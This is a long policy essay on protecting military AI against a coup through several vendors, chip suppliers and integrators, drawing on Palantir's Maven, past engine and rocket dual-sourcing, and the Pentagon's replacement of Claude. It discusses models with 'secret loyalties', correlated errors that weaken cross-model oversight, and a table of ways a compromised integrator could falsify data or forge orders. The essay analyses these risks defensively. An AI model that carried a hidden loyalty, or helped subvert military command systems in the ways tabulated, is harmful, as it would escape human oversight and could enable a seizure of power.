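Frontier developers depend less on Nvidia than its fame suggests. At the end of 2025, Google's TPUs had the computing power of almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about four fifths of the computing power Google owned. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips. A developer that already runs its models on three kinds of chip can shift work to the other two if one supplier fails or turns hostile, although it may lack the capacity to move all of it.

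OpenAI is also splitting its chip orders among suppliers. In July 2026, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which an AI investment firm publishes, counted OpenAI contracts for 26 gigawatts of computing: 10 with Nvidia, 10 for custom chips from Broadcom and 6 with AMD. Those shares give an effective number of 2.9 chip suppliers. But most of this capacity existed only as contracts, and Broadcom had not yet shipped the custom chip in volume. A challenger to Nvidia can also lose its independence, as Groq did when Nvidia acquired it in December 2025.

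Alternatives to Nvidia's chips help less with military systems than with the developers' own data centres. An army that wants to run Google's Gemini on its own premises may still depend on Nvidia, since Google announced in 2025 that it would offer this service on Nvidia's chips. TSMC makes the leading chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so switching between them does not protect against a halt in production in Taiwan. The alternatives are most useful if Nvidia favours some customers over others or comes under political pressure, because a second chip designer would not share those problems.

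### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Two vendors' models may give the same wrong answer even if they run on separate chips in separate clouds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. In one dataset, 71 models each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. The models matched 60% of the time, while random picks would have matched a third of the time. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, while chance would give 13%.

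Among the 71 models, two from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than two equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy mattered far more, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. A ministry that buys the most accurate models from several companies may therefore be choosing the ones most likely to share mistakes.

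Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure asks how much more they agree than independent models would:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In a simplified version that only checks whether each answer is right or wrong, two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If two models with that accuracy agreed on 91%, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

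Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

Both studies used results from the same public leaderboard, so they are not independent. They also cover older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, which have little in common with commanding a drone. Errors in the tests may account for part of the pattern, because models that choose the right answer are all marked wrong when the official answer is incorrect.

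Having several vendors still protects against a secret loyalty, but shared mistakes make it less useful to check one model with another. Suppose two models each accept one forged order in 100 as genuine. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept one forgery in 10,000. If they shared half their mistakes, both would accept one in 200.

### Twenty-seven programs and a missile

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in 1984 and reported the results in a 1986 journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

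Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and the worst was correct more than 99% of the time.

If failures were independent, the chance that more than one program fails on a given case would be

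P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. From the programs' individual failure rates, this predicts about 126 joint failures in a million cases. The actual number was 1,255, ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some programmers had misunderstood the same mathematics. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Every fault that Knight and Leveson found in more than one program appeared in programs from both universities, so distance between the teams had not prevented these shared faults.

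Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson had already conceded that the programs were short and that the result might not hold for other software. They also never concluded that extra versions are useless, and their published counts show that the versions helped. An average program failed about 702 times in the million cases. In a group of three chosen at random, at least two would have failed together about 37 times on average, compared with about once if failures had been independent. A majority vote of three was therefore about 19 times as reliable as one program, whereas independent failures would have made it more than 600 times as reliable.

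AI has made N-version programming cheaper, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to write many versions of a program. But if two military vendors use the same model to write their control software, both programs may have the same faults, which using separate teams was supposed to avoid.

Testing cannot establish that vendors' systems will fail independently in the rarest and most serious cases. Butler and Finelli made this point about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. An army would need to run billions of tests to observe a joint failure that happens once in a billion cases. It can instead look for common weaknesses by giving every vendor's system the same forged orders, misleading sensor data and attempted break-ins, then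 replace or retrain systems that fail in the same way.

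## Does the software that connects the models put one company in control?

A security force can buy models from four developers, run them in separate clouds and still send every request through one integrator's software. For more and more of the American armed forces, that integrator is Palantir, a data company that does not compete with the frontier developers. Whoever controls its software could interfere with the work of all four vendors without tampering with any of their models.

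### One request, step by step

An integrator's software combines data from many sources and enforces rules about what each user may see or do. When a user asks a question, the software sends the question and the relevant data to a language model. It then passes the answer to a person, another program or a weapon, and keeps a record.

The best-documented example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The think tank CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone and satellite images, and users can ask language models about what they see. Users then compare available weapons, order a strike and watch the result on the same screen.

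Suppose a loyal commander uses a system like this during a coup to stop a column of armed vehicles heading for the capital. A plotter who controls the software that connects the models could interfere at every step.

| Step | Normal operation | Possible interference | Would a second model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Drone video and unit positions appear on one map | Delay the video, or label the column as friendly | No, both models receive the same false data |
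| Check permissions | The commander's account lets him request a strike | Lock the account | No |
| Query a model | The software sends the question to the model the user picked | Rewrite the question, or send it to a tampered model | Only if the user can reach it another way |
| Rank options | The screen lists weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike | Hide the nearest loyal unit | Not if the change comes after the model answers |
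| Deliver the order | The chosen unit receives the order | Block it, or send it to a unit in the plot | No |
| Keep records | A log shows who ordered what | Delete or forge entries | No |

The commander could still use a telephone, and a unit that receives a strange order could call back. These checks get weaker as older systems disappear and fewer people handle the information. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Frank Whitworth, a former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, expected Maven to begin sending commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence by June 2026.

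A Palantir executive may not be able to do all of this alone. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon's AI office to take over Maven's administration, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). If government staff manage the accounts, the executive would need one of those staff to help, or would have to hide malicious code in an update. Government control of the accounts does less to restrain a head of state, because the staff answer to him.

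Government control can also be weaker in practice than on paper. An internal Army memo from September 2025, reported by Reuters, criticised a prototype command system that Anduril was building with Palantir and other companies. According to the memo, the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. The Army said it had since dealt with the problems, but the memo shows that an armed force can start using an integrator's software before being able to inspect it.

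### Maven, Lattice and Thunderforge

Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System in May 2024 and raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. The 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to give more people access, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

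The number of people using the Maven Smart System rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, Harper reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). During the war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Every regional command used it by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and a 2025 licence covers the whole Marine Corps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven gives everyone from front-line operators to the President a "single-pane-of-glass", or shared view. In a coup, false information in Maven could therefore reach the whole chain of command.

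Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September 2026, which would give it a permanent place in the budget. But the military may use Maven less deeply than the user numbers suggest. In August, unnamed sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had disclosed little evidence of Maven moving beyond fragmented deployments.

Palantir's software is also spreading into military supply and to allies. The US Army gave the company $48.1 million to modernise ammunition management (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). Someone who can misdirect ammunition could weaken a loyal brigade without touching its weapons. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a $300 million Polish contract in December.

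Lattice, software from the weapons maker Anduril, connects sensors, drones and interceptors so that one operator can direct many machines. Anduril won a $100 million contract in December 2024 to expand the Pentagon's Edge Data Mesh, which shares data between units in the field when connections are poor. In March 2026, the Army signed an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion over ten years. That ceiling also covers hardware, so it doesn't show how much the Army will spend on Lattice. Anduril also makes drones, so it can supply both the machines and the software that directs them.

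Thunderforge is a much smaller programme for military planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The first users were to be the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Stanley's May 2026 survey of the Pentagon's AI work does not mention Thunderforge. Meta bought 49% of Scale three months after the award, which made Scale's independence more doubtful.

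These programmes do not amount to three independent integrators. Thunderforge was designed to use Lattice, and Palantir and Anduril have worked together on Army software. Pentagon leaders have also suggested combining Maven and Edge Data Mesh into one programme. That could make it easier to pass information from headquarters to the front, but it would put two systems that might check each other under one office.

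### Replacing Claude while keeping Palantir

Until 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven. When the Pentagon banned Claude over Anthropic's usage restrictions, it kept Maven and replaced the model.

Replacing Claude was slow. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quotes Stanley's mid-March estimate that it would take more than a month just to start. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that the Marine Corps decided that month to use Maven without Claude. In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

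On 10 September, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said that Palantir's systems had completed the change "months ago", Vincent reports. Replacing Claude in Maven therefore probably took four or five months from the ban in late February. Removing Claude everywhere took until about October, past the Pentagon's end-of-August target, because Claude was part of several systems, according to a Korean summary of BBC reporting, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

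Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Both men have reasons to say the switch went smoothly, since Sankar sells the software and Michael's department is fighting Anthropic in court. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubt that the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite of difficulties removing Claude date from March, before most of that work was done.

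Neither Michael nor Sankar gave a cost, but much of it was probably staff time. Scientific American explains that engineers have to remove each connection to the old model separately, and that the new model must pass strict security reviews. Users also have to learn what mistakes the new model tends to make.

Replacing Palantir would be harder, because its software also holds the permissions, the working routines and the connections to the data sources. The Army already teaches Maven in its schools, and the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* mentions a standard eight-hour course for operators. If 100,000 users each needed eight hours to learn a replacement, the training alone would take 800,000 working hours. Google's departure in 2018 caused far less disruption because few people depended on the project yet.

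### The case for integrators

Without an integrator, each developer would have to build its own connections to military data, and each change of model would mean rebuilding them. A shared layer lets a new vendor use the existing connections. By October, according to Sankar, the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and the people building applications chose among them. The integrator had therefore helped the Pentagon move from a single model to several.

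Palantir also has a commercial reason to keep several models available. Sankar attributes the company's commercial growth to the ability to choose and switch models. As long as several developers compete, none can easily demand a large share of what Palantir charges. *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Palantir kept working with Anthropic after the ban. Palantir could therefore probably reconnect Claude fairly quickly if the Pentagon allowed it again. An integrator partly owned by a developer, as Scale is by Meta, has more reason to favour that developer's models.

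A force may use only one model even if its software can switch between several. Palantir calls its software model-agnostic, and its commercial customers could already browse a catalogue of models. Maven still depended on Claude alone until the ban, because the classified networks had no other frontier model.

Easy switching can also reduce the number of vendors. The Pentagon's ban required every contractor to remove Claude from its military products. A head of state could more easily remove an uncooperative developer if most units reached that developer's model through one integrator.

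### Owning the data and the interfaces

A government could start by owning the data and the technical descriptions of how programs connect to it. American taxpayers funded Maven's development, but Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the armed forces. They want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain its own data systems, though they accept that this will cost more at first.

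The Pentagon has taken a step in this direction with its War Data Platform, a data layer separate from Maven that Stanley calls the "single source of truth" for fighting and intelligence. If the government controls that layer, a new integrator could connect to it without first extracting years of data from Palantir. Officials could also check Maven's screens against the original data, which might reveal false information. But orders would still travel through Palantir's software until a replacement was running.

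Modular open-system rules have a similar effect. Since 2019, American law has required new major weapons programmes to use a modular design, with standard interfaces that let the government replace one part without rebuilding the rest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2025 that 14 of the 20 programmes it reviewed used a modular design at least to some extent. The reasons given for not using one included the extra time and money needed for the design work.

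The rules help only if they cover the integrator itself. According to CSIS, Maven can already take in detections from other companies' AI systems. This makes it easier to add products to Maven, but an army that wants to replace Maven needs open interfaces around Maven itself, including its permissions, records and links to weapons. Open interfaces and government-owned data both make it easier to switch integrators, but a force would still depend on its current one on the day of a coup.

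### Buying a second integrator

A second integrator can provide that independence if, like any spare vendor, it is already connected and in use. It needs its own sensor links, user accounts and routes for orders. A contract with a company that would need months to connect its software only makes a later switch easier.

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which gives users access to frontier models, is a partial alternative to Maven. Stanley reported in May that it had 1.2 million users, far more than Maven has. An officer could use it to get a second opinion on a plan, but it handles only unclassified work and could not replace Maven in a targeting request.

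If two integrators served the same headquarters, a false map from one would differ from the other's map, and officers would know to check by radio. This benefit disappears if both integrators copy their data from the same compromised source. It also shrinks if one is a subcontractor to the other, so the partnerships between Palantir and Anduril matter.

The Army has tried using different integrators for different units. For its new command system, it chose Anduril's team for the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin's for the 25th. This arrangement protects better against a coup than giving both products to one headquarters, because someone who takes control of one integrator does not gain access to the other division.

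The earlier illustration, in which each vendor has a 10% chance of being compromised, can include integrators. Suppose three equal forces use different models, and each integrator also has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. A force is lost if either its model or its integrator is compromised.

| Arrangement | At least two forces lost | All three lost |
|---|---|---|
| One shared integrator | 12.5% | 10.1% |
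| A separate integrator for each force | 9.5% | 0.7% |

Using three separate integrators greatly reduces the chance of losing the whole force, but it does less to protect a majority of it, because attackers have three integrators to target.

The National Guard is a good candidate for a separate integrator because governors normally command it and it has units in every state. But the Pentagon is instead extending Palantir's Maven system to the National Guard Bureau. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, an important federal police agency, also uses Palantir's software, so it already shares a supplier with the armed forces, even if their systems are not connected.

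Separate integrators would bring back some of the delays that Maven was meant to remove, because staff would again have to move information between systems. A government could limit the delays by building its own gateway for the few things forces must share, such as positions and orders. Officers could sign orders digitally with keys that no integrator holds. The receiving unit would then detect a forged or altered order, though a hostile integrator could still block a genuine one.

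## What does military dual-sourcing show about keeping a second supplier?

Dual-sourcing means buying the same kind of product from two suppliers. The American armed forces have done this for decades with engines, missiles and rockets, which gives some idea of what a second AI vendor would cost and when it would help. Having a second supplier nearly always costs more at first, but it has sometimes brought prices down later, and it has let work continue when one supplier's product failed.

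### Qualifying a supplier and splitting the order

The buyer first qualifies a second supplier, usually by paying for development and testing until the product is fit for service. It then splits each order between the two suppliers and changes the shares from year to year, giving more to the company with the better price and quality.

*Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel) describes several kinds of second sourcing. In a dual award, two companies each win part of the order. In a leader-follower arrangement, the original developer teaches another company to make its product. The AI equivalent of leader-follower would be a second company running a copy of the first company's model. This would protect against a secret loyalty no better than buying one model from several resellers.

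Besides the cost of qualification, the buyer loses some learning by repetition, because each factory makes fewer units. In a simple learning curve, the average cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. If the fall is 10% and A(n) is the average cost of n units, then

A(2n) = 0.9 × A(n)

Suppose a company can make 100 missiles for $5 million each, or 200 for $4.5 million each, which is $900 million in total. Splitting an order for 200 equally between two companies with these same costs would raise the production bill to $1,000 million, and qualifying the second company might cost another $50 million. Competition would have to cut the production bill by $150 million, or 15%, for the buyer to break even. A 70/30 split would only lower the bill to $989 million before any effect of competition, so the reason to vary the shares is to make the companies compete.

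A second supplier also insures the buyer against losing the first. If a buyer has a 10% chance of losing its only supplier, and the resulting delays would cost $1.5 billion, a second supplier is worth $150 million even if prices never fall.

### The fighter-engine competition

Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of engines for the F-15 and F-16 fighters until the Air Force brought in General Electric. *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* recounts that the Air Force asked both companies in 1983 to price about 2,000 engines under several purchasing plans. In February 1984 it ordered one year's supply, buying 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt & Whitney. This split raised the effective number of suppliers from 1 to 1.6.

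The Government Accountability Office's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* found that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force justified the extra cost by pointing to future savings, more responsive contractors and greater production capacity in a war.

Pratt & Whitney won back the larger share by fiscal year 1990, when it was to build 138 engines and General Electric 93, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business*. The first competing engines also had 5–15% more thrust than the old ones and were twice as reliable and twice as easy to maintain, according to a 1990 chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability*. Some of that improvement might have happened without a rival. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and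 Glennan, 1993) attributes the success partly to low technical risk, because both companies made small changes to existing engines.

Both companies also remained suppliers. When the Air Force planned to buy engines for its new F-15EX from General Electric alone, Pratt & Whitney protested in 2020 and forced a competition, Breaking Defense reports. General Electric won, but the Air Force still had two suppliers to choose from 36 years after it first split its orders between them.

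### The F-35's second engine

General Electric and Rolls-Royce developed the F136 engine to compete with Pratt & Whitney's engine for the F-35 fighter. In fiscal year 1996, Congress told the Pentagon to provide for engine competition, and by 2009 Congress had spent about $2.5 billion on the F136, according to *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* (Gertler, 2011). The Pentagon stopped requesting the money in its 2007 budget, but Congress kept providing it.

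Three studies disagreed about whether the second engine would pay for itself. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* estimated in 2007 that the engine needed another $3.6–4.5 billion, which savings of 10.3–12.3% would recover. GAO considered savings of that size reasonable based on past engine competitions. The Institute for Defense Analyses put the necessary savings at about 18% and did not expect competition to achieve them. A Pentagon cost office forecast no net savings. All three still expected competition to improve the aircraft's operational readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Still a Question of Short-term Economics*.

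The Pentagon considered the risk of depending on one engine supplier low. In 2010 it projected that keeping a second would cost a further $2.9 billion through 2016, partly because it expected to buy both engines without competition for four years while the second supplier gained experience. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* replied that past programmes had sometimes needed less time. The Pentagon ended the programme for the second engine, the F136, in 2011.

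The studies calculated the savings needed to break even but did not put a price on better readiness. A ministry that wants a second AI vendor as protection against a coup could likewise fail to justify the expense if it has to promise lower bills. It would do better to decide beforehand how much the protection is worth.

### Two rockets with one owner

In 2005, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only companies launching medium and heavy satellites for the US government, announced that they would combine their rocket businesses in United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Pentagon supported the plan because each team was getting less practice as launches declined, and the learning curve suggests that a single team would be more reliable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expected the merger to harm competition but approved it in October 2006 because the Pentagon believed that the security benefits were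 greater.

ULA kept both Boeing's Delta rockets and Lockheed's Atlas. If a fault grounded one family, the other could still fly, but a single company now set the price of both. Two AI models trained by different teams inside one company would likewise have separate designs but the same owner.

Kovacic, in *Competition Policy Retrospective*, reports that ULA completed 140 launches without a failure between 2006 and July 2020. He judges the decision to approve ULA sound so far, though he was one of the commissioners who voted for it. He concedes that nobody can know whether two separate companies would have done as well. ULA's two teams hardly mixed for years, which makes shared practice a less convincing explanation for its record.

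The new competitor was SpaceX, which had not yet launched a rocket successfully when the FTC approved the merger. The Pentagon and NASA had informally assured the FTC that they would try to help new suppliers. In 2008 NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the space station. SpaceX had a harder time with the Air Force. It sued the Air Force over a 2013 contract with ULA and dropped the case in January 2015, after the Air Force agreed to a clear timetable for certifying SpaceX's rocket, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2016, ten years after the merger, SpaceX ended ULA's monopoly on military launches by winning its first Air Force contract. Its price of $83 million was about 40% below what ULA had charged, and ULA then cut the price of its Atlas V by about a third.

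In April 2025, the Space Force divided 54 demanding missions among three companies. SpaceX received 28, ULA 19 and Blue Origin seven, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Systems Command Awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3*. The effective number of suppliers is 2.4, but SpaceX alone has 52% of the missions.

Keeping ULA was expensive. Space Systems Command (2025) assigned the first seven missions to SpaceX for $845.8 million and two to ULA for $427.6 million, or about $121 million and $214 million each. If the missions had been alike, giving all nine to SpaceX would have saved about $186 million, or 15% of the total. Some of the price difference may reflect ULA's missions being harder.

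The Space Force needed a second supplier within a year. In February 2026, a booster nozzle failed on ULA's new Vulcan rocket. The satellite still reached its orbit, but Vulcan did not fly again for nine months (Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket*, 2026). The Space Force moved a navigation satellite to a SpaceX rocket and gave ULA a later mission in exchange (Space Systems Command's *USSF prioritizes GPS III capability delivery timeline*). In October, it moved six launches to SpaceX (SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*, 2026). If all six came out of ULA's 2025 award, SpaceX's share of that award rose from 52% to 63%.

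By then, the other suppliers could not help. Blue Origin's rocket had exploded on its launch pad in May, before completing the flights it needed for certification. ULA's Vulcan returned to flight in November with a commercial cargo but failed about ten minutes into the flight, the first time ULA had ever lost a mission. *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026) adds that SpaceX plans to use Falcon 9, the rocket the armed forces rely on most, less often in favour of the much larger Starship. The Space Force had three companies under contract for its most demanding missions, but only SpaceX had a rocket ready to fly them.

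Two more companies, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, won permission in July to compete for military launches (Novelly 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list*). They may not add much capacity soon. The market-research firm Quilty Space found that even established rocket makers typically fly a new rocket two to four years late, and that new providers average fewer than three launches a year in their first five years.

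### From 51 prime contractors to five

A buyer with two suppliers today may have only one later if they merge. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reported that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon, had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. The remaining five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing, according to Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022). The number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to 3 between 1990 and 2020, according to *The State of the Base* (2022).

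The Pentagon could have prevented some of these mergers. Kovacic explains that the antitrust authorities rarely fight a defence merger that the Pentagon supports, because a judge would probably accept the Pentagon's view of national security. When the Pentagon opposed Lockheed Martin's purchase of Northrop Grumman in the late 1990s, the Justice Department sued and the companies abandoned the deal. A ministry that wants several AI vendors should therefore be ready to oppose mergers between them, though its opinion may count for less in AI, where it is a much smaller customer.

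The Pentagon's report found no significant link between consolidation and higher prices, according to JD Supra's *Report on the State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*. Losing suppliers can still be dangerous even if prices don't rise, because the buyer has fewer alternatives if a remaining supplier fails.

### Why a split award may not save money

Two suppliers who both expect a share of an order have less reason to undercut each other. Anton and Yao (1989), in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation*, modelled an auction in which companies know each other's costs and can bid for all or part of an order. They found that the buyer can pay a high price for a split order even when it is cheap to produce.

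Suppose making the whole order in one factory would strain its capacity and cost $1,000 million, while two factories could each make half for $450 million. In a winner-take-all auction, the companies would bid each other down to about $1,000 million. If they can also bid for half, each can ask $550 million for half and $1,100 million for everything. The buyer accepts the split and pays $1,100 million, since neither company offers the whole order for less. Each company earns a profit of $100 million. Neither has a reason to undercut the other, because winning the whole order with a bid just under $1,100 million would earn it slightly less than that.

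This can happen without the companies talking to each other. In *Coordination in split award auctions* (Anton and Yao, 1992), they no longer know each other's costs, but either can still block a split by asking a very high price for its part. Each therefore has to leave the other enough profit to accept the split. One reason to accept the higher price, also given in the 1989 article, is that the prospect of a share may encourage companies to invest before the auction.

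The theorists Riordan and Sappington (1989) were more sceptical, concluding in *Second Sourcing* that a second source of production is often of limited value and in many cases leaves society worse off than a single source.

Evidence from missiles is mixed. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) found that dual-sourcing lost money in all four programmes it examined. Lyon (2000), in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, found no apparent savings on simple missiles. For the average complex missile, unit costs were lower by the seventh year of dual-sourcing, though he could not say whether this justified the cost of teaching a second company to make the missile.

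*Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (Lyon, 2006) found that the Pentagon was more likely to use a second supplier after the first had quality problems. Simply comparing programmes with one and two suppliers could therefore make dual-sourcing seem to cause problems that came before it. After correcting for how the Pentagon chose which programmes to dual-source, the paper found that dual-sourcing reduced costs significantly. A buyer can reasonably hope for savings on a complex product bought over many years, but the case for a second supplier should not depend on them.

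### What is different about AI

The learning penalty is much smaller for AI than for missiles. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so a vendor that serves half of a force need not charge much more per user than one that serves all of it. Civilian customers and investors already pay for training the models, which is the largest fixed cost. The ministry mainly pays for security clearances, tests, connections to its networks and staff training.

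For the same reason, military orders can do little to keep a frontier developer in business. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 equates to about $68 billion a year. A military contract worth $1 billion a year would add 1.5% to that and pay for about nine days of the company's computing. If investors stopped funding Anthropic, such a contract would not save it. A developer can also afford to turn the armed forces down, as Anthropic did. Orders of that size matter more to a smaller vendor that specialises in drones or adapts open-weight models.

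A contract can keep a vendor ready. SpaceX grew with money from NASA and commercial customers, and the Air Force mainly helped by certifying its rocket and letting it compete. An AI developer with millions of civilian users may likewise need only staff with security clearances, an approved model on the classified network and some units that use it every day.

The Pentagon expected the F136 engine to take years to qualify, but a second AI vendor cannot take that long. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model that waited four years for approval would be twelve doublings out of date. A ministry would have to approve the vendor's staff and procedures once, then test each new model within weeks. The fighter engines suggest that small updates to a proven design carry less risk, but a new base model would still need the full set of tests.

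Shares of AI use are also less stable than shares of hardware. An engine bought in 1984 could power an aircraft for decades, so each year's split of purchases had a long-term effect on the fleet's mix of engines. Officers can abandon an AI model in an afternoon, so splitting spending evenly between vendors does not stop them from switching to the best model.

### A dual-sourcing rule for AI

The rule would need to treat vendors as separate only if they have different owners and base models, and require different clouds and integrators for at least part of the force. It would then set each vendor's share by how much of the force actually uses its AI. The ministry could calculate this from its own logs, with a separate figure for the units near the capital.

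Limiting every vendor to less than one third of the force would be enough to preserve a balance after any one of them left. The others would still run more than two thirds of the force, so none of them, with less than a third each, would have half of what remained. This limit requires at least four vendors.

Vendors should still earn larger shares for better work. Four vendors might each be guaranteed 15%, with the other 40% going to those that do best in tests and no vendor holding more than 30% in total. The result might be 30/30/25/15, an effective number of 3.8. If one of the two largest then left, the others would have 43%, 36% and 21% of the remaining force.

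Guaranteed shares could let the vendors charge too much, as Anton and Yao's model suggests. Alcalde and Dahm propose an auction in which the two best bids win shares that depend on every bidder's price. If the losing bidders are competitive enough, the buyer pays less than it would in an ordinary single-supplier auction. To keep prices down in the same way, a ministry could keep a fifth AI vendor qualified and let it replace the worst of the four. It could also refuse to pay much more than the vendors charge civilian customers for similar models, a comparison buyers can rarely make for missiles.

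A ministry should pay vendors separately for staying ready and for use. A vendor would receive a fixed fee for keeping its staff cleared, submitting each new model for testing and passing regular drills in which a unit switches to its model within a day or two. A vendor that failed the drills would lose the fee and stop counting towards the minimum number of vendors, so a ministry could not report four vendors when only one was ready.

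The rule also has to cover what happens when a vendor fails. Moving all of its units to the strongest remaining vendor would be quick, but it could give that vendor a majority, in the same way that the launch problems gave SpaceX more work. The ministry could instead divide the units among the other vendors, or let one vendor exceed its limit for a few months and then require a return to the limit. Contracts should let the ministry keep running an approved model on its own computers for a fixed period if the developer withdraws it for commercial reasons.

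Finally, a minimum share is safer in a multi-year law than in an annual budget. Congress rescued the F136 four years in a row, but its funding still depended on a new vote every year.

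## Can the United States keep several AI vendors in its forces?

The Pentagon has been trying to buy AI from several frontier developers since July 2025. But for months it used only one model, Anthropic's Claude, for its classified work, and it brought in replacements only after a dispute with Anthropic. By the autumn of 2026 it was using models from three developers and had shut out the fourth, Anthropic.

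### Four contracts and one model

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to help build AI agents for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Because the contracts had the same maximum value, the effective number of vendors by contract value was 4.

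The classified networks had only one AI vendor, Anthropic. Its model, Claude, had a long head start there because defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024 and Anthropic had completed an 18-month vetting process for Top Secret work. The Pentagon's Emil Michael admitted in September 2026 that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. Michael pointed out, Vincent reports, that the model might have fallen behind other frontier models.

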